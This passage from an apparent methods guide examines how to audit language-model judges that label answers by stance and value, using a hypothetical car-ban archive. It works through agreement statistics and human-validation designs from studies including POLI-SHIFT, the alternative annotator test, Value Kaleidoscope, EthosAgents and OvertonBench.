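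PPI++ can estimate the share of elites that are correctly filed, because that share is an average, but the judge's original labels don't improve the estimate. Those labels determined where all 80 elites were filed, so the share they give is 100% in both the checked set and the rest. The two cancel, and the formula returns the human figure. To improve on that figure, the auditor needs a second signal that differs between elites, such as how often repeated calls give the same label, or whether a model from another company agrees. The stratified audit uses a simple signal of this kind when it separates common cells from rare ones.

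### A 500-turn check and a 150-item check

Two published studies show how much a check's design matters compared with its size. *The Chameleon Nature of LLMs* (Ratnakar and Raghavendra, 2025) examined whether language models change their position when a user keeps challenging them. The study ran 1,180 conversations of 15 turns each on contested topics, and GPT-4o labelled each reply's stance as supportive, critical, balanced or unclear. The main result is the number of label changes per conversation, which averaged about nine for GPT-4o-mini and two for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

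That count is sensitive to mistakes by the judge, because one wrong label in a steady conversation looks like two changes of position. If 3% of labels were wrong at random, a model that never changed position would appear to change about 0.8 times per conversation. This would matter little for GPT-4o-mini's nine changes, but it could account for a good part of Gemini's two.

Ratnakar and Raghavendra reviewed 500 randomly chosen labels themselves. They describe "high qualitative agreement" and leave formal statistics to future work, but elsewhere they write that they designed the judge's prompt to ensure 100% agreement between human and judge. If they adjusted the prompt until the judge's labels matched their own view of these 500 turns, the result is weak evidence of agreement on other turns. They also reviewed the judge's output, whereas a blind rater would have chosen a label before seeing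 the judge's.

The sample itself was large enough. If blind raters had found no errors in 500 fresh turns, the 3/*n* rule would have put the error rate below 0.6%, and false changes below about 0.2 per conversation. The study would have had strong evidence for its stance labels with the same amount of reading time.

Kumar and colleagues learned more from a smaller check. They drew 50 judge-labelled responses from each of three open-ended tasks, balanced across nine types of bias and seven language models. Two of the authors independently annotated these responses using the judge's categories. Cohen's kappa between the judge and the annotators was 0.84 for the type of response, such as a refusal or a direct answer, and 0.79 for whether it contained a stereotype. Between the two annotators it was 0.87. The judge was weakest on long-form writing, where kappa for stereotypes was 0.76 and the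 annotators also agreed least with each other.

The paper gives only one human–human agreement figure per task and doesn't specify which of the two labels it refers to, so readers can't tell how close 0.79 comes to human agreement on stereotypes. The tasks had equal samples but very different numbers of prompts, from 816 to 3,767, and the overall kappas describe the balanced sample, not the full set of responses. GPT-5.4-mini was also both the judge and one of the seven models tested. A balanced sample of 150 includes about 21 responses from each model, enough for a first look at whether the judge treated its own answers differently, but the paper doesn't report agreement by model.

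## Checking stance judges against three annotators: the POLI-SHIFT study

Language models tend to shift their political answers towards the views that a question's wording suggests. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) measures this with POLI-SHIFT, a dataset and testing framework that covers ten contested topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Like the car-ban archive, the study required a judge that can place a short written opinion on a five-point stance scale. The researchers checked their judges against people and published enough detail to show where the judges and the people disagree.

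Ten models answered questions in at most 50 words. Some questions came in matched pairs that swapped politically loaded terms. For example, one asked about military assistance to "the Ukrainian government" and the other about assistance to "the Kiev regime". Other questions contained an assumption, such as that immigration depresses wages.

The language models Gemma 3 27B, Command A and Llama 4 Scout then judged the answers. Each scored every answer from 1 to 5 without information about which version of the question it answered or which model wrote it. Each answer's final score was the median of its three scores.

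### What 64% exact agreement does to a grid

For the human check, three members of the research team each rated the same 200 answers, 20 from each topic and 100 from each kind of question. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues compared the median of the three people's ratings with the median of the three judges' ratings. They also compared the people with one another and the judges with one another.

| | Correlation | Same level | Within one level | Same side |
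|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human median and judge median | 0.85 | 64.0% | 95.0% | 80.5% |
| Two people (average of three pairs) | 0.77 | 54.5% | 90.6% | 75.9% |
| Two judges (average of three pairs) | 0.79 | 64.8% | 91.8% | 78.7% |

"Same side" here means the same one of three categories: against, neutral or for.

The correlation of 0.85 is the figure that the paper puts first, and it suits a study that compares averages. It is of little use for filing answers, because a judge that scores everything one level too high can still have a perfect correlation. The other three figures are more informative, and together they reveal what kinds of mistakes the judges made. The two medians differed on 72 of the 200 answers:

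| Disagreement between the medians | Answers |
|---|---|
| Same side, different strength | 33 |
| Neutral against a neighbouring level | 29 |
| Two levels or more | 10 |

If the judge of the car-ban archive did equally well with five stance levels, it would put about 29 of the 80 elites in a different row from the one people would choose, not counting any errors in the value labels. Merging the levels into against, neutral and for would reduce that to about 16. On the five-level scale, only about four of the 80 would be off by two levels or more, so someone browsing the archive would rarely see an answer that looked badly misplaced.

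Some of those 29 would be due to the raters. Two raters chose the same level for only 54.5% of answers, so even the median of three ratings is a noisy standard.

The paper gives no agreement figure corrected for chance, but we can calculate an upper limit. Chance agreement on five levels is lowest, at 20%, when all five are equally common. Nominal alpha therefore can't be higher than about (0.64 − 0.20) ÷ 0.80 = 0.55 for the two medians, or 0.43 for two people. The true values are lower because the ratings clustered at one end of the scale. Both limits are below Krippendorff's lower cut-off of 0.667, so the five levels are too fine for any rater to classify single answers reliably.

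### One annotator's idea of neutral

One of the three annotators agreed noticeably less with the other two than they did with each other. This annotator's ratings were closer to the middle of the scale, while the other two and most of the judges used one extreme heavily. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues suggest that this annotator rated answers that hedged or declined to take a clear position as neutral. They infer this from the spread of the ratings. The explanation is plausible, but asking the annotator could have confirmed it.

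Taking the median only partly removes the effect of a cautious annotator. If two annotators choose 4 and 5, the median is 4 when the third chooses 3, but 5 when the third chooses 5. A cautious annotator who is outvoted on which side an answer takes can therefore still make the result milder. This may explain some of the 33 answers on which people and judges agreed about the side but not the strength.

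The human study of *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* had similar trouble with neutral texts, even though it used other topics and much weaker judges. The label itself is probably at fault. Consider three answers about the car ban:

- "A ban would clean the air and hurt the shops, and the two effects are about equally important." (balanced)
- "This is a complex issue, and residents should consult their local authority." (evasive)
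- "A ban is worth trying, as long as disabled drivers are exempt." (mildly for)

A stance scale orders answers by how much they favour the ban. The last answer clearly belongs one step above the midpoint. The balanced answer can reasonably go at the midpoint, since it weighs the two sides and finds them equal. The evasive answer doesn't belong on the scale, because it would read the same whatever its writer thought of the ban.

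Most labelling schemes group balanced and evasive answers together. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) assembled questions that divide people, including moral dilemmas and political controversies. In one test, GPT-4o answered the questions freely and then labelled each of its answers as taking one stance, the other stance or neither. The labelling instructions defined "neutral" as explicitly supporting neither stance, or as supporting both and remaining impartial. An answer that made a strong case for each side therefore got the same label as one that made no case for either.

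This merger reduces the variety in an archive. If the judge gives a balanced answer and an evasive one the same value label, both fall in the same neutral cell, which can keep only one. If the judge also scores smooth, inoffensive prose higher, the archive may keep the evasive answer.

The share of answers that count as neutral also depends on the options given. On questions where web pages give conflicting evidence, 31% of GPT-4o's free answers were neutral, but the share rose to 85% when the prompt let it choose a neutral verdict. On moral dilemmas from an online advice forum, it rose from 21% to 73%. Part of the increase may come from a change of labeller, because a separate step labelled the free answers, while the model stated its own verdict when it had a neutral option. Even so, the differences are large enough that the raters, the judge and the model that writes the answers should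 all have the same options. The benchmark's original annotators had no neutral option, so their responses can't be used to check a neutral label.

It would be better to ask raters two questions. The first is whether the answer takes a position, sets out both sides without choosing, or avoids the issue. If it takes a position, the second is which side it favours and how strongly. An auditor could then compute agreement separately for each question. If one rater treats every hedge as neutrality, the disagreement would show up on the first question instead of lowering agreement on the whole scale.

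Radharapu and colleagues also found that models that stay neutral when they answer a question often take sides when they judge other people's arguments. On topics from a debate website, 94% of GPT-4o's own answers were neutral, but when it compared an argument for each side, it declared a tie only 18% of the time. Judging the quality of arguments is separate from labelling their stance, but a judge that favours one side could help misfiled answers from that side win cells that belong to the other.

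### Three judges and three reversal rates

Researchers often use a panel of judges, hoping that individual mistakes will cancel out. Comparing the panel with the human ratings shows how much it helped here. The table also gives each judge's count of reversals, which are matched pairs of questions where changing only the loaded terms moved a model's answer to the other side of neutral. Anyone can download open-weight models, while closed models are available only through a company's service.

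| Judge | Correlation with human median | Same side as human median | Reversals, open-weight models | Reversals, closed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.79 | 75.5% | 8.4% | 1.2% |
| Command A | 0.87 | 79.9% | 7.8% | 0.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 80.9% | 20.5% | 11.3% |
| Median of the three | 0.85 | 80.5% | 9.8% | 1.2% |

The panel did no better than its best member on either measure of agreement with people, though nobody could have known beforehand which member that would be. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, similarly found that taking the majority label across several models and prompts gave no improvement over a single model with four labelled examples in its prompt. A panel also can't correct a misreading that all its members share.

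The choice of judge made little difference to the average effects measured in open-weight models' answers. For example, changing the loaded terms moved Mistral Large's average stance by 0.80 points when the panel scored it, and by 0.76 to 0.84 points when a single judge did. Across all ten models and both kinds of question, a single judge's estimate differed from the panel's by 0.09 points on average.

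The reversal rate was far less stable, ranging from 7.8% to 20.5% for the same 805 pairs. Unlike an average, which depends on the distance between two scores, a reversal depends on which answers the judge treats as neutral. If one judge scores a pair of answers 3 and 5, and another scores them 2 and 4, the difference is two points in both cases, but only the second counts as a reversal.

Open-weight models reversed about eight times as often as closed ones by the panel's scores, but less than twice as often by Llama 4 Scout's. They reversed more often than closed models under every judge. The direction of the reversals was also consistent across judges, with at most 1% of pairs reversing against the wording under any of the four scoring rules.

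The human check gives no reason to trust Llama 4 Scout's outlying reversal rate less than the other two judges' rates, since Scout put answers on the same side as the human median slightly more often than they did. But the check wasn't designed to settle which rate is right. The annotators rated answers singly, and a judge that disagrees with people about the side of one answer in five can't reliably measure reversals that occur in one pair out of ten. A better check would sample matched pairs, have people rate both answers, and count the reversals in the human ratings.

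Coverage has the same weakness as the reversal rate, because whether a cell counts as filled depends on which side of a boundary the judge puts an answer. An auditor with several judges should therefore calculate coverage from each judge's labels as well as from the panel's. If one judge's labels filled 80 cells of the car-ban archive and another's filled 60, that range would be more informative than the median.

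### Answers that no human rated

All 200 answers in the human check came from the open-weight models. POLI-SHIFT also covers three closed models, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and the judges agreed much less about their answers:

| Pair of judges | Correlation, open-weight | Correlation, closed | Same side, open-weight | Same side, closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 and Command A | 0.75 | 0.56 | 73.0% | 51.5% |
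| Gemma 3 and Llama 4 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 70.2% | 39.7% |
| Command A and Llama 4 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 78.1% | 57.8% |

Gemma 3 and Llama 4 put closed models' answers in the same category only 39.7% of the time. Two judges choosing at random among three equally common categories would agree 33% of the time.

A narrow range of scores can lower a correlation even when the judges are no less accurate, and that may have happened here. A narrow range doesn't explain why the judges also chose the same side less often, unless many of the closed models' answers were close to the boundaries of neutral. If those models hedge more, that would explain both declines. It would also mean that the answers people never rated are the kind that the human annotators agreed on least.

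Some of the average effects are also less certain for closed models. For Claude Haiku 5.5, changing the loaded terms had an estimated effect of 0.32 points using the panel's ratings, but only 0.13 using Gemma 3's. For GPT-6 Luna, the estimate was 0.53 using Gemma 3's ratings and 0.26 using Command A's. All of these effects are positive and statistically significant, so they still support the finding that wording matters. GPT-6 Luna is the most susceptible closed model according to Gemma 3 and the panel, but Command A's ratings rank Claude Haiku 5.5 as the most susceptible.

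The human check therefore supports the judges' scores for the seven open-weight models and leaves those for the closed models untested. Fiedler's exam-marking experiments showed how far one judge's accuracy can differ between two models' answers, and disagreement among judges is a sign that this may be happening. An auditor can calculate that disagreement for every answer without human raters, before deciding which answers people should read. Here it would have flagged the closed models. The same applies to an archive when someone replaces the model that writes the answers, even if the judge and the question stay the same.

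### Would the judge do as well as another person?

Whether 64% is good enough depends partly on how well a person would have done against the same reference, and the 54.5% for two people doesn't show that. In the alternative annotator test, Calderon, Reichart and Dror make the comparison by leaving out one human rater at a time:

1. Set aside one rater, and keep the others as the reference.
2. For each answer, calculate the share of the remaining raters whose label the judge matches, and do the same for the rater who was left out.
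3. Count the answers on which the judge did at least as well as that rater, and those on which the rater did at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
4. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the rater's share minus a margin, ε (epsilon), which allows for the lower cost of using a judge.
5. Repeat for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

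Suppose three raters label an answer about the car ban 4, 4 and 3, and the judge labels it 4. If we leave out the third rater, the judge matches both remaining raters and the third rater matches neither, so the judge wins. If we leave out the first rater instead, the judge and the first rater each match one of the remaining two, so they tie.

The margin can decide the result. Suppose that, over 100 answers, the judge does at least as well as the left-out rater on 70, and the rater does at least as well as the judge on 75. With a margin of 0.2, the judge wins (*p* = 0.02) even though the rater was closer to the others slightly more often. With a margin of 0.1, it doesn't (*p* = 0.25). Calderon and colleagues used 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers, because expert time costs more. That makes sense when choosing how to spend a budget, but an auditor who wants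 to know whether the labels are accurate should use a small margin or none, because the price of expert time doesn't affect their accuracy.

They recommend at least three raters and 50 to 100 items, so the POLI-SHIFT sample is large enough. The test requires the individual ratings, but the published averages allow a rough version. If every pair of annotators correlated at 0.77, a fourth annotator's ratings should correlate with the average of the first three at about 3 × 0.77 ÷ √(3 + 6 × 0.77) = 0.84. The single judges correlated with the human median at 0.79, 0.80 and 0.87, and the panel at 0.85. By this estimate, the panel is about as good as one more annotator from the same team.

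The full test might be less clear because one annotator favoured neutral. When that annotator is left out, the other two form a consistent reference, and the judges are compared with someone who is easy to beat. When either of the others is left out, the remaining two often disagree, which makes it hard to show that anyone does better. To pass, the judges would need to win one of those two harder comparisons.

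Calderon and colleagues warn that high disagreement among raters usually makes a judge less likely to pass, but that a researcher could also recruit weak raters to make a judge look good. They ask researchers to report how well the raters agreed and, if agreement was low, to use a margin below 0.1 and more items.

In their own experiments, on nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models passed with some kind of prompt, but success varied within a single task. On photographs of skin lesions, every model they tested passed for features involving colour, but the models did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, so the pass rates are out of date, but an auditor should still expect a judge to pass on some labels and fail on others.

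*AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the idea to studies in which different people rate different items, as when raters divide up an archive. The method repeatedly draws a panel of human ratings for each item, replaces one with the judge's, and checks whether the panel's agreement drops. On real data, language models passed in about half the setups, and about 100 items were often enough.

Passing either test means only that a judge can stand in for one more rater of the same kind. If two raters choose the same stance level 54.5% of the time, a judge could pass and still leave an archive with many unreliable rows. The original test also gives its best score to a judge that always chooses the majority label, so a judge that correctly identifies an answer as evasive loses points if most of the raters took it for mild support.

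A judge can also pass the test while failing on rare stances, because few of the test answers express them. Calderon and colleagues offer a version of the test for unbalanced labels, and an auditor could also run the test separately on answers from rare cells. Each run needs 50 answers, so the auditor would have to group cells together.

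## Agreement on which values an answer expresses

The other coordinate of a cell in the car-ban archive is its value label, which is harder to audit than a stance. Take this answer:

> Children in the flats by the ring road breathe the exhaust of commuters who live in the hills. Keep the cars out.

Nearly every reader would say the answer strongly supports the ban. One rater labels its value "fairness" because one group suffers for another's convenience, and a second labels it "security" because the answer is about children's health. Both can point to words that support their choice, and neither is wrong.

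Values such as fairness and security have no order, unlike stance levels, which fall along a scale. An answer can also appeal to several values at once, but it takes only one stance.

A text can endorse a value, imply it or merely mention it. "The vintage-car parade is a fine tradition, but no parade is worth a child's asthma" mentions tradition and endorses health. *Identifying the Human Values behind Arguments* (Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an argument that anyone who commits a crime should be prosecuted, even if they felt forced to commit it. The argument names no value, but a reader can infer proper behaviour or a safe country as the value behind it. Raters need to know which cases count. For an archive of appeals to values, endorsed and implied values should count, but values that an answer mentions only to dismiss should not.

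### Alpha when raters may tick several values

Suppose two raters tick every value that an answer appeals to, from a short list of fairness (F), security (S) and tradition (T):

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | F | F | F, S | F, S | S | S | S | T | T | F |
| Rater 2 | F | F | F | S | S | S | F, S | T | F, T | S |

One way to measure agreement is to treat each value as a separate yes-or-no question and compute nominal alpha for it. The raters disagree about fairness on four of the ten answers, so the observed disagreement is 0.4. Ten of their 20 ratings for fairness are "yes", so the expected disagreement is 2 × 10 × 10 ÷ 380, or 0.526. Alpha for fairness is therefore 1 − 0.4 ÷ 0.526 = 0.24. It is 0.62 for security and 1.00 for tradition.

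The auditor can see from these figures which definition needs work. But the perfect score for tradition is based on only two answers, and a single missed tick would have lowered it to 0.63.

The alternative is to compare whole sets of labels. If two sets count as equal only when they match exactly, the raters agree on five answers and alpha is 0.36. Exact matching treats the third answer as a complete disagreement, even though both raters saw fairness and differed only on security. A set-based distance, such as the Jaccard distance, gives partial credit. The Jaccard distance is the number of values that only one rater chose divided by the number that at least one rater chose. It is 0.5 for the third answer and 1 for the tenth, where the sets have nothing in common. The average distance is 0.3, compared with 0.65 for two sets drawn at random from the pool, so alpha is 0.54.

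Ordinal alpha suits ratings of how strongly an answer expresses one value, such as whether it appeals to fairness not at all, in passing or as its main point. It doesn't suit the value labels themselves, because they have no natural order. An auditor could number twenty values alphabetically and compute it, but translating the list into French would change the order and therefore the result.

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory arranges values in a circle, with values that tend to conflict on opposite sides. An auditor could measure disagreement by distance on that circle, so that mixing up two neighbouring values counts as a small mistake. But two values can conflict in people's lives and still be easy to confuse in a text, so it would be worth also reporting nominal alpha, which counts all mix-ups equally.

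The judge in the car-ban archive gives each answer only one value label. It is better for raters to tick every value that applies and then mark the main one, which the auditor can compare directly with the judge's label. Accepting the judge's label whenever it is among the values a rater ticked is a worse test, because it becomes easier to pass the more values the rater ticks. A label picked at random from twenty would pass 5% of the time if raters ticked one value per answer, and 20% of the time if they ticked four.

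### Where the twenty categories come from

Kiesel and colleagues built the first dataset of values behind arguments. It contains 5,270 short arguments, most of them from the United States, and three crowdworkers labelled each one for 54 values. To identify implied values, the workers imagined asking the person making the argument why the thing in question was good. For each value, they then decided whether the person might reply "because it is good to" followed by that value.

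The average alpha for the 54 values was 0.49, well below Krippendorff's lower cut-off of 0.667. The values belong to twenty broader categories, most of them taken from Schwartz's theory, and agreement on the categories could be higher or lower. If one worker chooses "have equality" and another chooses "be just", they disagree about two values but agree on the category that contains both. But a single careless "yes" to any of the five values under personal security adds the whole category, which could lower agreement.

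Kiesel and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to the difficulty of judging 54 values at once, and suggest training annotators on the arguments that divided them most. The workers spent an average of two minutes and 40 seconds on each argument, or about three seconds per value, so rushing may also have contributed to the disagreement.

The broader categories can hide differences between values. Good health, having no debts and a comfortable life all fall under personal security. An archive built on these categories could put "a ban would prevent asthma" and "a ban would save families the cost of a car" in the same cell and discard one of them.

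Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues (2023), in *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments*, extended the collection to 9,324 arguments and had three workers answer the same 54 questions about each. Their examples show that a text can appeal to justice directly or indirectly. One argument for economic sanctions is that they ensure that citizens are treated fairly. Another argument is that courts upheld broad state powers in past epidemics when the disease threatened white Americans and people with political influence. The injustice is only implicit in the second argument, so a rater has to infer it.

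*Taking a SEAT* (2025) applied the 54 labels to the reasons that residents of a Dutch municipality gave for their choices about energy policy, a subject closer to the car-ban question. The researchers grouped the labels into the twenty categories only after annotation, to keep the analysis manageable. An auditor who does the same should recompute agreement after grouping, because the groups determine which cell an answer goes in.

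### Students, models and one senior researcher

Agreement can be low even when the list of labels is short. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues, 2026) reports low agreement with only three classes, taken from appraisal theory, a linguistic account of how speakers evaluate things. "Affect" covers feelings, "Judgement" ethical assessments of people's character or behaviour, and "Appreciation" assessments of things. Judgement is the closest to a value label.

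Twenty-four linguistics students labelled the sentences of 22 TED talks, two to a talk. They decided whether each sentence was evaluative and, if so, chose one or more classes for it. A senior researcher labelled a random sample of 440 of the sentences, and the study used those labels as the standard for evaluating three language models.

| Krippendorff's alpha | Evaluative or not | Affect | Judgement | Appreciation |
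|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two students | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Two students and the senior researcher together | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| One student and the senior researcher (estimate) | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Qwen and the senior researcher | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Llama and the senior researcher | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Mistral and the senior researcher | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

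The combined alpha for three people includes the agreement between the two students. The estimates in the table exclude that agreement on the assumption, as in *Tiny Moves*, that a combined alpha is the average of the pairwise ones. They are rough because the published figures are averages over eleven subject areas. All three models still seem to have agreed with the senior researcher more than a typical student did, though only slightly more on Appreciation.

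This could mean that the models are better at the task, since the senior researcher had worked with the theory before, while some of the students struggled with English or lost concentration. But the models may only be closer to one person's reading. The researchers tried three prompts and kept the one whose results best fitted the senior researcher's labels, which favours that person's reading of borderline sentences, though they left the sentences used for this choice out of the later comparison.

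A second senior researcher could help settle the matter by labelling the same 440 sentences. If the two experts agreed at 0.70, the first expert's labels would reflect something that trained readers share, and a model that came close to them would be doing well. If they agreed at only 0.25, the models would already match one expert about as well as another expert does, and there would be no way to tell whose labels were right.

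The models are not accurate enough to sort answers by value. They identified only 16% to 22% of the sentences that the senior researcher had labelled as Judgement, and often labelled the others as Affect. An archive sorted this way would have very few answers under ethical appeals and many under feelings. Imamovic and colleagues conclude that neither the human nor the machine labels are reliable enough to train a classifier.

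An extra label for ambiguous sentences didn't help. The models and the senior researcher never applied it to the same sentence.

### Choosing a label and approving one

The annotators in these studies chose labels without seeing anyone else's labels. In other studies, people judge whether a label that a model has already chosen is acceptable. Results from the two designs are not comparable.

Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Value Kaleidoscope*, had GPT-4 list and explain the values, rights and duties that bear on 31,000 situations, such as telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings. For a tenth of the situations, three crowdworkers read the entries with their explanations and judged their relevance and quality. Individual ratings were "good" 97% of the time, and all three workers approved 91% of the entries. But Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was only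 0.04.

Sorensen and colleagues attribute the low kappa to the lopsided ratings, but if each worker had approved 97% of the entries at random, all three would also have approved the same 91% of them (0.97³). Nearly all of GPT-4's entries may well be relevant, but the ratings don't show which few are not, because the workers hardly ever rejected the same entry.

Approval also hides the kind of disagreement that matters most for an archive. Both raters of the ring-road answer would probably accept either "fairness" or "security" if they saw it as the judge's label. Suppose 40 of the 80 elites have two defensible values each, and raters working independently are equally likely to choose either one. Two raters would then agree on about 20 of those 40 and on all of the other 40, or about 60 out of 80 (75%). If they saw the judge's labels first, they could approve all 80.

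Raters may approve a label because it is defensible, even if they would have chosen a different one, but classifying an answer requires the label a reader would choose. A fluent explanation makes them more likely to approve, because it can supply a connection they would not have made themselves. One remedy is to attach wrong labels to some of the answers without telling the raters which. If they approve 97% of the judge's labels but also 70% of the wrong ones, the 97% is much weaker evidence that the judge's labels are right.

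The wording of the question also matters. The quality check asked whether an entry was relevant, and a value can be relevant to somebody else's view of a situation without the rater sharing that view. When Sorensen and colleagues asked roughly 600 people from varied backgrounds whether they themselves agreed with the entries, average agreement was 81%. Only 8% agreed with an entry suggesting that tenants might have a duty of gratitude to tip their landlord.

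Workers in the quality check could also add missing values, and did so 0.35% of the time. In the second study, people reported a missing perspective 30% of the time, although many wrote only "yes" or something that didn't fit the categories of value, right and duty. Given this gap, the rarity of suggestions in the first study isn't evidence that GPT-4's lists were complete. Thinking of a missing value takes more effort than approving a listed one, and paid workers have little reason to make that effort.

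### A narrow interval around an unchecked score

Some systems have to express many values in a single response. EthosAgents, described in *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (Zhong, Shetty and colleagues, 2025), does this for questions such as whether to refuse a vaccine for political reasons. A language model invents six people with different values and roles and writes a comment for each. Another model combines the comments into one response.

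The test set lists the relevant values, rights and duties for each situation. The researchers measured how well a response covers this list using an entailment model, which estimates whether one text follows from another. The coverage score may be an average of the model's confidence. It doesn't appear to be the share of entries covered, because one situation, about refusing to share junk food with a morbidly obese person, has seven entries and a score of 0.21, while covering one entry would give 0.14 and covering two would give 0.29.

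When Qwen2.5-7B wrote the final responses, average coverage was 44.27%, which is outside the paper's 95% confidence interval of 42.24% to 43.70%. Two of the paper's other five intervals also exclude their averages. An interval calculated from the same results should contain their average, so the intervals may come from a different run.

Zhong and colleagues take the narrow intervals as a sign that the coverage scores are stable across situations and the results reliable. The half-width of such an interval is about

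1.96 × *s* ÷ √*n*

where *s* is the spread of scores between situations and *n* is the number of situations. The test set has 1,649 situations, so a spread of 15 percentage points gives a half-width of about 0.7, which is close to the published one. Four times as many situations would halve it.

The formula does not account for whether a person would find the same values in the responses. If the entailment model gave credit for values that a response mentions only to dismiss, and this added eight points to the average, the interval would be just as narrow but around a figure eight points too high. Adding situations would narrow the interval without correcting this error.

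The error could also differ between the methods being compared. EthosAgents instructs its model to include two or three core moral values in every comment, along with specific rights or duties. An entailment model may detect a value more easily when the text names it. A response from another method that appeals to the same value without naming it could then score lower, even if readers would find the value in both.

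For the human check, two co-authors compared pairs of anonymised responses to 100 situations and decided which one better reflected pluralistic values, or whether it was a tie. They didn't have to say which values a response expressed, so the check doesn't measure agreement about those values and can't validate the coverage scores.

Fleiss' kappa between the two was 0.378. If wins, losses and ties were equally common, that would mean they agreed on about 59% of the pairs. The paper attributes the disagreement to the difficulty of the task and notes similar levels in earlier work, including Modular Pluralism, a method that consults models trained on particular communities. That makes 0.378 normal for the field, though not necessarily sufficient.

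Sorensen and colleagues similarly had pairs of crowdworkers decide whether GPT-4 or another system had produced the better list of values. Agreement (kappa) was 0.394 on which list covered more and 0.052 on which was more accurate. Workers also preferred systems that listed more values. They may have agreed more on coverage partly because anyone can see which list is longer, and raters could favor a long response for the same reason.

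An auditor could check EthosAgents directly by pairing responses with single values from the list and asking people whether each response expresses the value it is paired with. With a few hundred pairs, drawn at random for each method, the auditor could estimate the entailment model's average error and correct the coverage scores for it.

### Errors to repair or readings to keep

Researchers disagree about what to do when raters choose different values. On one view, low agreement means the codebook (the written rules for labelling) is unclear or the annotators need more training. Kiesel and colleagues used software to merge the three workers' answers into one set of labels per argument. They checked by hand the 48 arguments that had more than ten values after merging, and kept only the five to seven most common values for each. Both steps rest on the assumption that there is a correct set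 of labels to recover.

Some disagreement fits this view. One sentence in the TED talks included both a remark that biologists get furious with the speaker and a claim that there is absolutely no evidence yet of life beyond Earth. One student labelled the first part and missed the second, while the other did the reverse. Imamovic and colleagues suggest dividing long sentences into clauses, having annotators mark the words behind each label, and specifying in the rules whether implied evaluations count. These changes would help with the car-ban answers too.

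Wu and Bodhwani describe the opposing view, perspectivism, as rejecting the assumption that every subjective item has one correct label. Perspectivist researchers keep each person's rating, and some train models to predict the whole range of responses. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025) works in this direction by trying to identify the arguments whose values people will read differently.

In another TED talk, the speaker says, "I think it's been a weird 100 years." One student labelled this Appreciation and the other Judgement. Imamovic and colleagues prefer Appreciation because years are things, but they concede the speaker may also be judging how people have behaved. A stricter rule would make annotators agree on this sentence, but neither reading would be wrong, so the higher agreement would not mean that the labels better describe what readers perceive.

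An auditor can partly separate real differences in interpretation from noisy labeling by giving raters some of the same answers again a few weeks later. If one rater labels an answer about a ring road "fairness" both times and another labels it "security" both times, they probably read it differently. If each rater changes their label, the labels are noisy and the codebook needs work. Stable disagreement can also come from a misunderstood definition, so it helps to ask raters for their reasons.

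Recording how readers differ over which values an answer expresses takes more raters than finding the majority view. If 90% of readers would choose fairness and 10% security, three raters would still split 27% of the time. If readers were evenly divided, three raters would be unanimous 25% of the time. Three labels therefore can't distinguish a small minority's disagreement from a substantial division, but ten or more begin to.

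When measuring coverage, the auditor can preserve disagreement more simply by having each rater label all 80 elites and calculating coverage separately for each rater, as with several judges. If three raters' labels fill 58, 61 and 64 cells, the archive is about equally varied for all of them, however often they disagree about single answers. If their labels fill 42, 60 and 75 cells, how varied the archive is depends on the rater.

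The raters' backgrounds matter more on this view, because their labels describe how a particular group reads a text. Kiesel and colleagues used only crowdworkers in the United States, although some of the arguments came from Africa, China and India, and they warn that such workers might misread the values implied in a text from another culture. Similarly, people who live by the ring road may find an appeal to fairness in an answer that raters from elsewhere read only as a complaint about traffic.

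## Asking people whether their own view is represented: OvertonBench

People who live by the ring road can tell an auditor whether an answer expresses their own view, which no outside rater can do. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces OvertonBench, a benchmark based on this kind of judgment. It collects people's opinions, groups the people by viewpoint, and then checks whether each group feels that a language model's response represents it. It does not use stance levels or value labels.

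The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that a society treats as reasonable. A response is fully pluralistic in this sense if it includes every view in that range.

### From opinions to a score

The study recruited 1,208 people in the United States, chosen to match the population in age, gender, ethnicity and political party. It used 60 questions, 15 of them political (such as gun control) and 45 about everyday values (such as whether children should look after their parents in old age). Each participant received three questions at random and did three things for each:

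1. Write an opinion of 75 to 300 characters.
2. Read eight language models' responses and rate how far each one represented the participant's own perspective, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully).
3. Vote "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten opinions, mostly written by other participants.

This produced 1,208 × 3 × 8 = 28,992 ratings, from about 60 people per question.

OvertonBench identifies viewpoints from votes rather than the wording of the opinions. Software groups people who voted alike and chooses the number of groups, so no language model decides which opinions belong together. A group's viewpoint counts as covered if its members gave the response an average rating of at least 4. Coverage is the share of groups covered, and a model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over all questions.

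Suppose 60 residents answer the car-ban question, fall into four groups, and rate one response:

| Viewpoint | People | Average rating | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban cars to clean the air | 30 | 4.4 | Yes |
| Keep cars, because shops need them | 18 | 3.6 | No |
| Ban cars but exempt disabled drivers | 8 | 4.1 | Yes |
| Ban cars only at weekends | 4 | 2.5 | No |

Coverage is 2 out of 4, or 50%. Weighted coverage, which counts each group by its size, is 38 out of 60, or 63%.

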